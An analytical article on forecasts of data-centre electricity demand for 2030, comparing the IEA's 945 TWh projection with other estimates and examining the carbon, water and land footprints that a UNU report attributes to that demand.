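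The ranking also compares data centres in 2030 with countries today. World electricity demand should grow by about 17% between 2025 and 2030, so any country that now uses more than about 800 TWh, and whose demand grows at that rate, would use more than data centres by 2030.

The press release compares 945 TWh with the electricity use of Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. Together these countries use about 315 TWh, so 945 TWh is three times as much. But the comparison makes data centres look enormous mainly because people in the three countries have so little electricity. Their 650 million people use only about 490 kilowatt-hours each per year, compared with a world average of roughly 3,500. At the world average, 945 TWh would supply about 270 million people.

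That may be the point, since inequality is one of the report's main subjects. According to the IEA, data centres in the United States used around 540 kilowatt-hours per American in 2024. That is more than the average person in those three countries uses for everything, though some of the data centres also serve people abroad. The IEA expects the American figure to exceed 1,200 by 2030, and Africa's to rise from less than 1 kilowatt-hour per person to slightly less than 2.

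### Small world share, large local share

Data centres' share of electricity in a single country can be far from the world average. In Ireland, their share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, more than all of the country's urban households used. Aczel and colleagues report that EirGrid, the grid operator, responded by pausing approvals for new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

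The share in the United States is lower but rising fast. The Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025) puts it at about 4.4%, up from 1.9% in 2018, and cites a prediction that it could reach 12% by 2028. The share is probably higher now. If 4.4% corresponds to the IEA's figure of 183 TWh for 2024, and total American demand grows by 2% a year, the IEA's projection implies a share of 5–6% in 2026 and about 9% in 2030. On the same assumptions, data centres would account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030, compared with 9% worldwide.

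Elsewhere the shares are much smaller. In 2024, data centres used just under 2% of the electricity in Europe, about 2% in Japan, 1.1% in China and 0.5% in India, according to the IEA. China's data centres use more electricity than Europe's, but their share is lower partly because China's industrial demand is so large.

National figures can also hide how concentrated demand is. Electric vehicles will add more to world demand than data centres, but they charge at many places across a country, while a data centre needs a large amount of power at a single point on the grid, often close to other data centres. According to The Star's article, a 100-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and some of those under construction could use as much as two million households. At that ratio, one of the largest would draw about 2,000 megawatts. Running at full load all year,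 it would use 17.5 TWh, which is 0.05% of the world's electricity in 2030 and about a fifth as much as Belgium uses.

If AI used 3% of the world's electricity, some regions could have severe shortages while others saw hardly any effect, because a grid operator in Dublin or Virginia can't use spare power from a grid on another continent.

### From electricity to carbon, water and land

Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating 945 TWh would emit 399 million tonnes of CO2e (greenhouse gases expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide). It would also use 9.3 trillion litres of water and 14,500 square kilometres of land. The last two columns show the footprint of each kilowatt-hour, calculated by dividing these figures by the electricity generated.

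| | 2025 | 2030 | Per kilowatt-hour, 2025 | Per kilowatt-hour, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | – | – |
| Carbon | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes | 422 g | 422 g |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.32 trillion litres | 10.0 litres | 9.9 litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 154 cm² | 153 cm² |

The values for the two years are the same apart from rounding, so the report assumes that the mix of coal, gas, hydropower and other sources won't change by 2030.

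The three footprints are the 945 TWh converted into other units using world averages, so they also contain no new information about data centres. This method would give the same 399 million tonnes and 9.3 trillion litres if the 945 TWh were used to make steel or charge cars. Data centres' shares of the carbon, water and land footprints of the world's electricity are therefore all just under 3%.

### Carbon emissions with a changing power mix

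The IEA expects renewables to supply 37% of the world's electricity in 2027, up from 33% in 2025. It forecasts that emissions from power stations will rise by about 1% in 2026 and level off in 2027, while demand grows by 7.5% over the two years. Emissions per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall by about 6%. If they kept falling at that rate until 2030, the UNU report's method would give about 340 million tonnes of emissions instead of 399 million.

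The IEA also estimated emissions for the same 945 TWh, using the power mix of the regions where data centres are. It projects that emissions will rise from 180 million tonnes in 2024 to a peak of around 320 million in 2030, while emissions per kilowatt-hour consumed fall from 434 to 339 grams. The UNU figure for 2030 is 25% higher. The two estimates also differ in what they include, because the IEA counts only carbon dioxide. But their current values per kilowatt-hour, 422 grams for the UNU and 434 for the IEA, are within 3% of each other, so most of the gap in 2030 probably comes from the UNU report's assumption that the power mix stays the same.

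However, the IEA's figure may understate how much carbon data centres add. The IEA assumes that they use the same mix of electricity as their local grid, including new wind and solar power. Without the data centres, some of that wind and solar power could have replaced coal. Growing demand can also keep old power stations open. Aczel and colleagues mention the coal-fired Clover Power Station in Virginia, whose owners have postponed its retirement until 2045 as demand from data centres rises. To find out how much carbon data centres add, researchers would have to model the grid with and without them, which neither organisation did.

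These figures are small next to the world's total emissions. Data centres caused about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 2024, and Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports that the IEA expects 1% by 2030, or 1.4% if AI grows faster. The UNU report's 399 million tonnes would be 1.1% of the 2024 total. Data centres' share of emissions is lower than their share of electricity use because cars, boilers and factories also burn fuel. But the IEA expects emissions to grow up to 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation.

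According to the UNU report, 6.7 billion seedlings would need ten years to absorb the 399 million tonnes from a single year of data centre emissions. Turnbull-McRae repeats the 6.7 billion figure. The comparison is easy to misread because permanently offsetting emissions at that level would require planting another 6.7 billion seedlings every year.

### Land for power stations, reservoirs and crops

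The 14,500 square kilometres, about ten times the area of Mexico City, is likewise for the electricity supply, including land for power stations, fuel extraction and reservoirs. Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* calls it the "data centre land footprint", which sounds like the area the buildings occupy.

The land figure, unlike the carbon figure, could be too low for 2030, because the world is building more wind farms and onshore wind, like bioenergy and hydropower, needs a lot of land per kilowatt-hour. British electricity, which relies heavily on wind and bioenergy, takes more than four times as much land as the world average in the UNU report's calculation. Farmers can still grow crops between wind turbines, however, so not all of the land is lost to other uses.

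The land footprint also depends on where data centres are located. The United States, which the IEA expects to account for 45% of data centres' electricity use in 2030, has one of the lowest land footprints per kilowatt-hour among the 20 places in the report, while Germany and the United Kingdom have some of the highest. A country-by-country total could therefore be considerably higher or lower than 14,500 square kilometres.

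### Water for electricity, not for cooling servers

Turnbull-McRae wrote that AI could "deplete more water for cooling" each year than the world's population needs to drink. At two litres a day each, 8.2 billion people drink about 6 trillion litres a year, so 9.3 trillion litres would be more than they need. But the 9.3 trillion figure comes from multiplying 945 TWh by 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average water use for generating electricity, and excludes water that evaporates in data centres' own cooling systems.

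Cooling uses far less water. In *Tech Thirst*, an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy, Le and Selvaraju estimate that data centres could consume 644 billion litres a year by 2030, or 388 billion if operators conserve water. These amounts are 4 to 7% of the UNU figure and at most about a tenth of what the world drinks.

Zawya's article could cause the same misunderstanding, because its headline puts data centres' "water consumption" next to their power consumption, as though data centres used both on site. Tom's Hardware's *AI is set to consume up to 600 billion gallons of water* distinguishes water for cooling from water for electricity, but seems to mix imperial and US gallons. It converts the UNU report's 4.5 trillion litres for 2025 to "just under a trillion gallons", which is right only for imperial gallons. Its figure for American data centres is in US gallons, which are about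 a sixth smaller.

Electricity's water footprint is so large mainly because of hydropower. Water evaporates from reservoirs, and the researchers attribute this loss to the electricity the dams produce. Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and Sweden, which depend heavily on hydropower, have water footprints per kilowatt-hour more than twice the world average. Bioenergy also adds to the total, presumably because growing the crops takes water.

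The IEA estimates that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water in 2023 and projects 1,200 billion for 2030. The 2030 figure is about an eighth of the UNU's 9.3 trillion litres, even though it also includes water for cooling and for making chips. However, the IEA's list of electricity sources omits hydropower, and for bioenergy it counts only the water used in processing. About two-thirds of the 560 billion litres was for supplying energy, or roughly 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. The UNU figure is nearly ten times as much per kilowatt-hour, so most of it is probably evaporation from reservoirs and water for bioenergy crops.

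Using a world average also inflates the total. American electricity has a water footprint at least 43% below the average, according to Aczel and colleagues. If they had applied the American value to American data centres and the world average to the rest, the 2030 total would have been at most about 7.5 trillion litres.

### Should the water count?

There is a good case for including the water that power stations use in a data centre's total. The IEA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre of the largest type in the United States consumes around 2 million litres a day, as much as 6,500 households, and that over 60% of this is indirect. A company that reported only its cooling water would leave out most of the total. It could also appear to save water by switching to a cooling system that evaporates less but needs more electricity, while a power station elsewhere used more water.

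The water figures also matter when a company chooses where to build. If it moves its servers to a grid with a lot of hydropower, it cuts its emissions but becomes dependent on reservoirs that may run low in a drought.

The case against attributing water loss to data centres is strongest for hydropower. A reservoir loses about the same amount of water whether or not a data centre uses the electricity, and many reservoirs also store water for farms and cities, so how much of the loss to attribute to electricity is debatable. The IEA expects wind, solar, gas and coal, rather than hydropower, to meet most of the additional demand, and wind and solar use at most a hundredth as much water as fossil fuels. Data centres' growth to 945 TWh will therefore cause far less additional evaporation than the 4.8 trillion litres a year suggested by the difference between the report's two totals.

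Adding up litres from different parts of the world is also of limited use, because water is scarce in only some of them. Aczel and colleagues compare the 9.3 trillion litres with the basic domestic needs of everyone in Sub-Saharan Africa, but water that evaporates from a reservoir in Canada could never have reached a household in Nigeria. Greenhouse gas emissions from different places can usefully be added up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

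On balance, the water used to generate the electricity should count, but separately from cooling water, and with hydropower shown on its own. Smaller amounts can matter more to the people nearby. In 2021, a year of severe drought, Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water, after earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed the data centres ever since. Those 84 million litres are 0.002% of the water that the UNU report attributes to the world's data centres in 2025.

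## How other estimates of data-centre demand compare

Most organisations that forecast data centres' electricity use now expect it to exceed the IEA's figure of 945 TWh in 2030. The newest world estimates range from about 1,100 TWh to over 2,200 TWh. But the highest ones start from a much larger estimate of what data centres use today, and other widely quoted figures are for one country, a later year, or power capacity rather than electricity use. On a comparable basis, most estimates fall between about 950 and 1,350 TWh, or 2.8 to 4% of the world's electricity.

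### Estimates for the whole world

Gartner raised its forecast for data-centre electricity use in 2030 from 980 TWh in November 2025 to over 1,200 TWh in June 2026. Its estimate for 2025 hardly changed (448 TWh, then 447), so the increase comes entirely from faster expected growth. Gartner now expects use to grow by almost 22% a year until 2030, compared with 14.4% in the IEA's latest projection.

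BloombergNEF (2026), Bloomberg's energy research business, estimated in May that data centres used 500 TWh in 2025. Its press release also gives a figure of 1,114 TWh "by 2050", which it describes as both 3.6% and a tenth of world demand. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* repeated both shares without comment. The 1,114 TWh is probably the figure for 2030, because it is 3.6% of about 30,900 TWh, which world demand would reach in 2030 or 2031 at BloombergNEF's growth rates. The tenth would then be the share in 2050.

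BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. That is roughly twice the IEA's base case for the same year, which is about 1,200 TWh. If demand grew at a constant percentage rate from 500 TWh in 2025 to 2,354 TWh in 2035, it would reach about 1,085 TWh in 2030, which is another reason to think that the 1,114 TWh figure is for 2030.

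The investment bank Goldman Sachs publishes its forecast as a percentage. In March 2026, its *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) raised expected growth in data-centre demand between 2023 and 2030 from 175% to 220%. An article on the trading platform Webull puts the result at 1,350 TWh, which implies that the bank starts from about 420 TWh in 2023. The IEA's slides from 2024 give only 361 TWh for 2023. From that baseline, growth of 220% would give about 1,155 TWh, and the IEA's 945 TWh amounts to growth of 162%.

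The financial information company S&P Global has published two much higher figures for 2030. S&P Global (2025) gave over 2,200 TWh as a "high growth view" of potential demand, and a 2026 report by the company gave 1,550 TWh as a "power sector perspective". The growth rates published with these figures imply that data centres already used about 1,100 TWh in 2025 by the first estimate and 740 to 880 TWh by the second. Gartner, the IEA and BloombergNEF all put that year's use between 447 and 500 TWh. S&P may be counting power that utilities have set aside for data centres, whether or not they use it. Its growth rates are not unusual, however. If the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 grew by 12 to 16% a year, as in the 2026 report, it would reach 855 to 1,020 TWh in 2030, a range that includes the IEA's own projection.

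Some sources that appear to confirm the 945 TWh figure only repeat it. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* has a chart with the same total for 2030, but both it and the UNU report take their data from the IEA.

### Estimates for one country or for AI alone

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which developed the method the IEA uses, updated its US figures in June 2026. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh, compared with 426 TWh in the IEA's 2025 report. Their figures for 2024 are close, at 192 and 183 TWh respectively, so the disagreement is about growth. Both reports exclude cryptocurrency mining.

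*Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity in 2030. The projection includes cryptocurrency mining and starts from the data centres operating, under construction or announced in each state. An EPRI fact sheet gives the range as roughly 380 to 790 TWh.

Shares like these are hard to compare because forecasters also disagree about the national total. The 649 TWh projected by Smith and colleagues is 11.8% of the American total they use, but would be about 14% of the total implied by EPRI's high scenario. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centres will use 10% of American generation in 2030 in its baseline case and 14% in its high-growth case.

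Forecasts for China differ even more. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports an industry projection of 774 TWh for the country's data centres, almost three times the IEA's 277 TWh. If that is nearly four times present use, the starting figure must be around 200 TWh, about double the IEA's figure for 2024. One year's growth could explain only a small part of this difference. The industry projection probably covers more kinds of facility or assumes heavier use of them.

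Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the development of AI, counts only AI chips. It estimates that running all the chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly as much as New York State's peak demand.

### Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt measures power, the rate at which a data centre can draw electricity. To get the electricity it uses in a year, one also has to know how much of that capacity it uses on average, which engineers call the load factor:

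energy in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × load factor

The property consultancy JLL expects the world's data-centre capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. Gartner's figures for 2025, 104 GW of capacity and 447 TWh of electricity use, imply average use of 49% of capacity. At that rate, JLL's 200 GW would use about 860 TWh a year (200 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.49).

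BloombergNEF estimates less capacity than Gartner for 2025 (84 GW) but more electricity use (500 TWh), which implies a load factor of 68%. At that load factor, JLL's 200 GW would use about 1,190 TWh. JLL's forecast can therefore imply that the IEA's figure is 10% too high or 20% too low, depending on the load factor. BloombergNEF and Gartner probably define capacity differently. Gartner may be including equipment that companies have not yet filled with servers.

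Comparing gigawatts directly can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. EPRI's high scenario has 94 GW in 2030, according to a slide by EPRI (2026), while Smith and colleagues convert their central estimate to 148 GW. But EPRI's figure must be close to average use, because 94 GW running all year would come to about 820 TWh, only slightly more than EPRI's 790 TWh. The 148 GW is the grid connection capacity that data centres would need if they used half of it on average, so their average use would be 74 GW, less than in EPRI's high scenario.

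At a load factor of 50%, the 30 GW for AI chips comes to about 130 TWh a year, close to the upper limit of 155 TWh that the IEA's figures imply for AI-focused data centres in 2025.

The table gives the newest figure from each body, with the conversions in brackets.

| Body | Date | Scope | Year | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2026 | World | 2030 | 950 TWh | Counts equipment |
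| UNU report | June 2026 | World | 2030 | 945 TWh | Copied from the IEA, not independent |
| Our World in Data | 2026 | World | 2030 | 945 TWh | Copied from the IEA, not independent |
| BloombergNEF | May 2026 | World | probably 2030 | 1,114 TWh | Energy-system scenario |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | World | 2035 | 2,354 TWh | Market forecast |
| Gartner | June 2026 | World | 2030 | over 1,200 TWh | Market forecast by type of server |
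| Goldman Sachs | March 2026 | World | 2030 | 220% above 2023 (1,155 to 1,350 TWh) | Bank's forecast |
| S&P Global | 2026 | World | 2030 | 1,550 TWh | Power-sector scenario |
| JLL | 2026 | World | 2030 | 200 GW (860 to 1,190 TWh) | Consultancy's capacity forecast |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | United States | 2030 | 649 TWh | Counts equipment |
| EPRI | February 2026 | United States, with cryptocurrency | 2030 | 380 to 790 TWh | Adds up projects |
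| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | United States | 2030 | 10 or 14% of generation | Energy-system scenarios |
| China Daily | September 2026 | China | 2030 | 774 TWh | Industry projection |
| Epoch AI | Data to end of 2025 | World, AI only | 2025 | 30 GW (130 TWh) | Counts chips sold |

Gartner's forecast is only partly independent of the IEA's. Lawrence Berkeley and the IEA use the same method and have both used data from IDC, so their disagreement over the United States is more informative than agreement would be.

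### How each method can go wrong

One advantage of counting equipment is that somebody has to buy a server before it can use electricity. But the result also depends on how forecasters think companies will run the servers. Smith and colleagues changed their assumptions a few at a time to see how much each mattered. If AI chips last four years instead of five, their estimate of electricity use in 2030 is 9% lower. If AI servers answering requests run at 30% utilisation instead of 20% and draw more power when idle, the estimate is 21% higher for the same machines.

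Forecasts of sales can also change quickly. IDC's analysts can see orders only six months to two years ahead. Its latest forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 is up to 50% lower than its earlier ones, while its revenue forecast has risen. Smith and colleagues conclude that companies are buying fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. Someone who counted chips without adjusting for how powerful they are would wrongly conclude that electricity use was going to fall.

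Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips already sold, so it doesn't rely on forecasts. Its researchers take sales from the financial documents of five manufacturers, which leaves out smaller ones. They multiply the number of each chip by its maximum rated power, then multiply the result by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking and cooling. This treats every chip as running at full power, including any that don't yet have a building to run in, so Epoch AI describes the result as the power the chips would require, not the power they use.

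The 2.5 multiplier comes from a single type of Nvidia system and may become outdated as people use AI differently. Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that agents need many ordinary processors to coordinate their work, and quotes Amazon as seeing "massive CPU demand" as a result. A fixed multiplier would not reflect any change in the ratio of AI chips to ordinary processors.

Another problem with forecasts based on future chip deliveries is that there may not be enough data centres to run the chips. BloombergNEF made two forecasts for the United States in July 2026, Utility Dive reported. The first, based on the data centres it considers likely to open, is 118 GW in 2030. The second, based on expected chip deliveries, is 42 GW higher. If those chips are all delivered, either developers will find more sites than BloombergNEF expects, or many of the chips will go abroad or into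 storage.

The simplest method is to extend a trend, and the result depends almost entirely on the years chosen. Continuing the 12% annual growth of the five years to 2024 would bring data centres' use to about 820 TWh in 2030. Starting instead from Gartner's 565 TWh for 2026 and continuing that year's 26% growth would bring it to about 1,440 TWh. Mytton criticises a variant, common until recently, in which people forecast demand by multiplying the energy of one AI query by the growth in users.

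### Why announced projects overstate demand

A forecast based on projects starts with what developers say they will build, but many of those projects are never built. Stuart Okin, a director at Ofgem, the British energy regulator, told City AM that 100 GW of data-centre projects were in the queue for the grid and that "clearly that's not all going to be able to connect".

Developers can also enter the same data centre in several queues. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt site, but doesn't know which utility can connect it first, may apply to three. The utilities' combined forecasts then include 1,500 megawatts, although at most one of the sites will open. Adding gas and electricity requests together could also count the same project twice. City AM reports that over 100 British data-centre projects have asked for gas connections because of delays in getting grid power, so a project may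 be waiting for both.

Even data centres that open often use less power than requested, because developers ask for oversized connections at first and then fill the buildings with servers gradually, according to the IEA. If the 500-megawatt site in the example used half its connection on average, it would draw 250 megawatts, a sixth of what the three utilities had counted. EPRI therefore advises planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline, not as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

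Ohio offers some evidence of how many requests are speculative. After the utility Ohio Power introduced a tariff that makes large customers commit money before it connects them, its pipeline shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. Some developers may have moved to states with easier terms, so the withdrawn requests were not necessarily all speculative.

Forecasters therefore count only part of the pipeline. EPRI's low scenario assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be operating by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Forecasters choose these fractions by judgement, and their choices account for much of the difference between 380 and 790 TWh.

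Goldman Sachs' forecast for the United States depends on data centres being built on schedule. The bank's analysts expect capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027. At a load factor of 70%, this would mean 66 GW of demand, according to the American Public Power Association. A constant 66 GW would be 578 TWh a year, well above the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for 2028. To reach 95 GW, developers would have to add 36 GW in 2027, compared with 8.5 GW in 2025. If a third of that new capacity opened a year late, demand would be about 8 GW lower, or more than 70 TWh over a year.

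### How past forecasts fared

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor reputation, mainly because a few were far too high, such as the 1999 warning about the internet. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 and found only two reliable sources, Lawrence Berkeley and the Borderstep Institute in Germany. Both published their own models, while many other writers extrapolated from very little public data.

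More recent forecasts have also been too high. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* quotes an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. Gartner's figure for this year is 565 TWh, a little over half as much. The older estimate would still be far too high even if it included cryptocurrency mining.

Since 2024, however, most revisions have been upward. EPRI announced in 2024 that data centres could use up to 9% of American electricity by 2030. That was its highest scenario, at about 403 TWh according to Energy Central, but 9% is the lowest scenario in EPRI's 2026 edition. The original upper limit lasted less than two years, which is a good reason to be wary of "up to" in the Live Science headline.

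Banks and market researchers have also raised their forecasts. Goldman Sachs (2025) raised its growth forecast from 165% to 175%, then to 220% three months later. BloombergNEF now expects data centres to use 7% of the world's electricity in 2035, up from 4.5% in the outlook covered by Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants*. BloombergNEF also found that US data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than it had forecast, with the largest difference in Texas.

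These revisions are not all independent evidence, because the forecasters follow the same announcements and read one another's work. If those announcements are too optimistic, the forecasts will all be too high. The 16% miss is more convincing because it was measured against the capacity developers had installed, although installed capacity is not the same as electricity used.

Lawrence Berkeley's record is more mixed than the others'. Its 2024 report projected that the United States would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, and Smith and colleagues' new central estimate for that year is near the middle of that range. But they also lowered the figures for past years slightly, partly because IDC had reduced its count of graphics processors sold in 2023 and 2024. They estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of what the laboratory had expected.

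### The case that 945 TWh is too low

Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence that the IEA's figure is too low, because they use broadly the same method with newer data, including shipment data available up to November 2025, seven months after the IEA published its projection. They describe the IEA's figure for the United States as "substantially lower" than theirs and attribute the difference mainly to forecasts of server and chip shipments.

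Replacing the IEA's 426 TWh for the United States with Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh, or 3.5% of the world's electricity. This is close to what Gartner and BloombergNEF expect. Even the lowest figure in Smith and colleagues' range, 521 TWh, is 22% above the IEA's. They got it by setting every uncertain input to its lowest value at once, a combination they consider unlikely.

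One weakness in this argument is its treatment of custom AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself. IDC had no breakdown by country, so Smith and colleagues assumed that all of these chips go to the United States, although Google also rents out its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Adding the full excess in their American estimate to the IEA's world total would therefore count some chips twice. The effect is probably modest, because the American total was still 578 TWh when they reduced shipments of both custom chips and graphics processors by 15%.

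A more serious objection is that they do not model sudden changes in supply chains or the availability of power. The IEA kept its central estimate at 950 TWh in 2026 because of such shortages. Gartner also warns that the grid will be unable to meet the needs of future data centres, but it forecasts more than 1,200 TWh. It is unclear how far its forecast allows for this constraint.

The American grid gives some idea of how much these limits matter. The country has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity in one year, according to BloombergNEF research reported in Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW*. At BloombergNEF's load factor of 68%, the US growth that the IEA projects between 2024 and 2030 requires about 6.8 GW of new capacity a year, and Smith and colleagues' projection requires almost 13 GW. The United States would have to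 roughly match its record every year to reach the IEA's figure, and nearly double it every year to reach the higher one.

Developers can exceed the record by building their own power stations, and BloombergNEF's base case assumes they will. It projects that American capacity will grow from 47 GW in 2025 to 118 GW in 2030, a level that grid connections alone, at 7.1 GW a year, would not reach until 2035. Goldman Sachs' count of 8.5 GW added in 2025 also suggests that some capacity is already opening without a grid connection, or that the two firms count differently. The IEA's figure for the United States therefore looks somewhat low. But a shortage of gas turbines limits how quickly developers can build their own power stations, and a world total of 1,200 TWh would require them to overcome several shortages at once.

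### The case that it is too high

Few organisations that publish forecasts expect data centres to use much less than 945 TWh. Doubts about this figure come mainly from people who study how such forecasts have failed and from reporters who cover the obstacles to construction.

Mytton is "always skeptical" of the highest scenarios, because companies have a financial incentive to use less electricity and have eventually done so in the past. Mytton also suspects that extreme figures are more useful for getting press coverage than for planning. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, argues that AI companies face serious problems with community acceptance, energy supply and the fundamentals of their business, and that something will have to change. Any of these problems could leave fewer servers running in 2030 than the IEA's projection assumes.

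But the incentive to save electricity does not seem to be slowing growth yet. Gartner, the IEA and BloombergNEF estimate that data centres' electricity use rose by 16 to 20% in 2025, faster than the rate needed to reach the IEA's projection. Mytton also accepts that AI companies can't repeat the largest saving of the 2010s, because their buildings are already efficient. New hardware could still save electricity, but Wilson, an EPRI researcher quoted in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, said that a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to have much effect on demand through 2028.

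The obstacles that Gearino describes are harder to dismiss, and EPRI's low scenario suggests how much they could reduce demand. In that scenario, most of the planned projects are unfinished in 2030, but American data centres still use about 380 TWh. Replacing the IEA's American figure of 426 TWh with 380 TWh lowers its world total only to about 900 TWh. For the total to fall much further, construction would also have to slow in China and elsewhere, or companies would have to leave many servers idle.

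From the evidence, Mytton expects American data centres to use 400 to 600 TWh a year around the end of the decade. The IEA's 426 TWh is near the bottom of that range.
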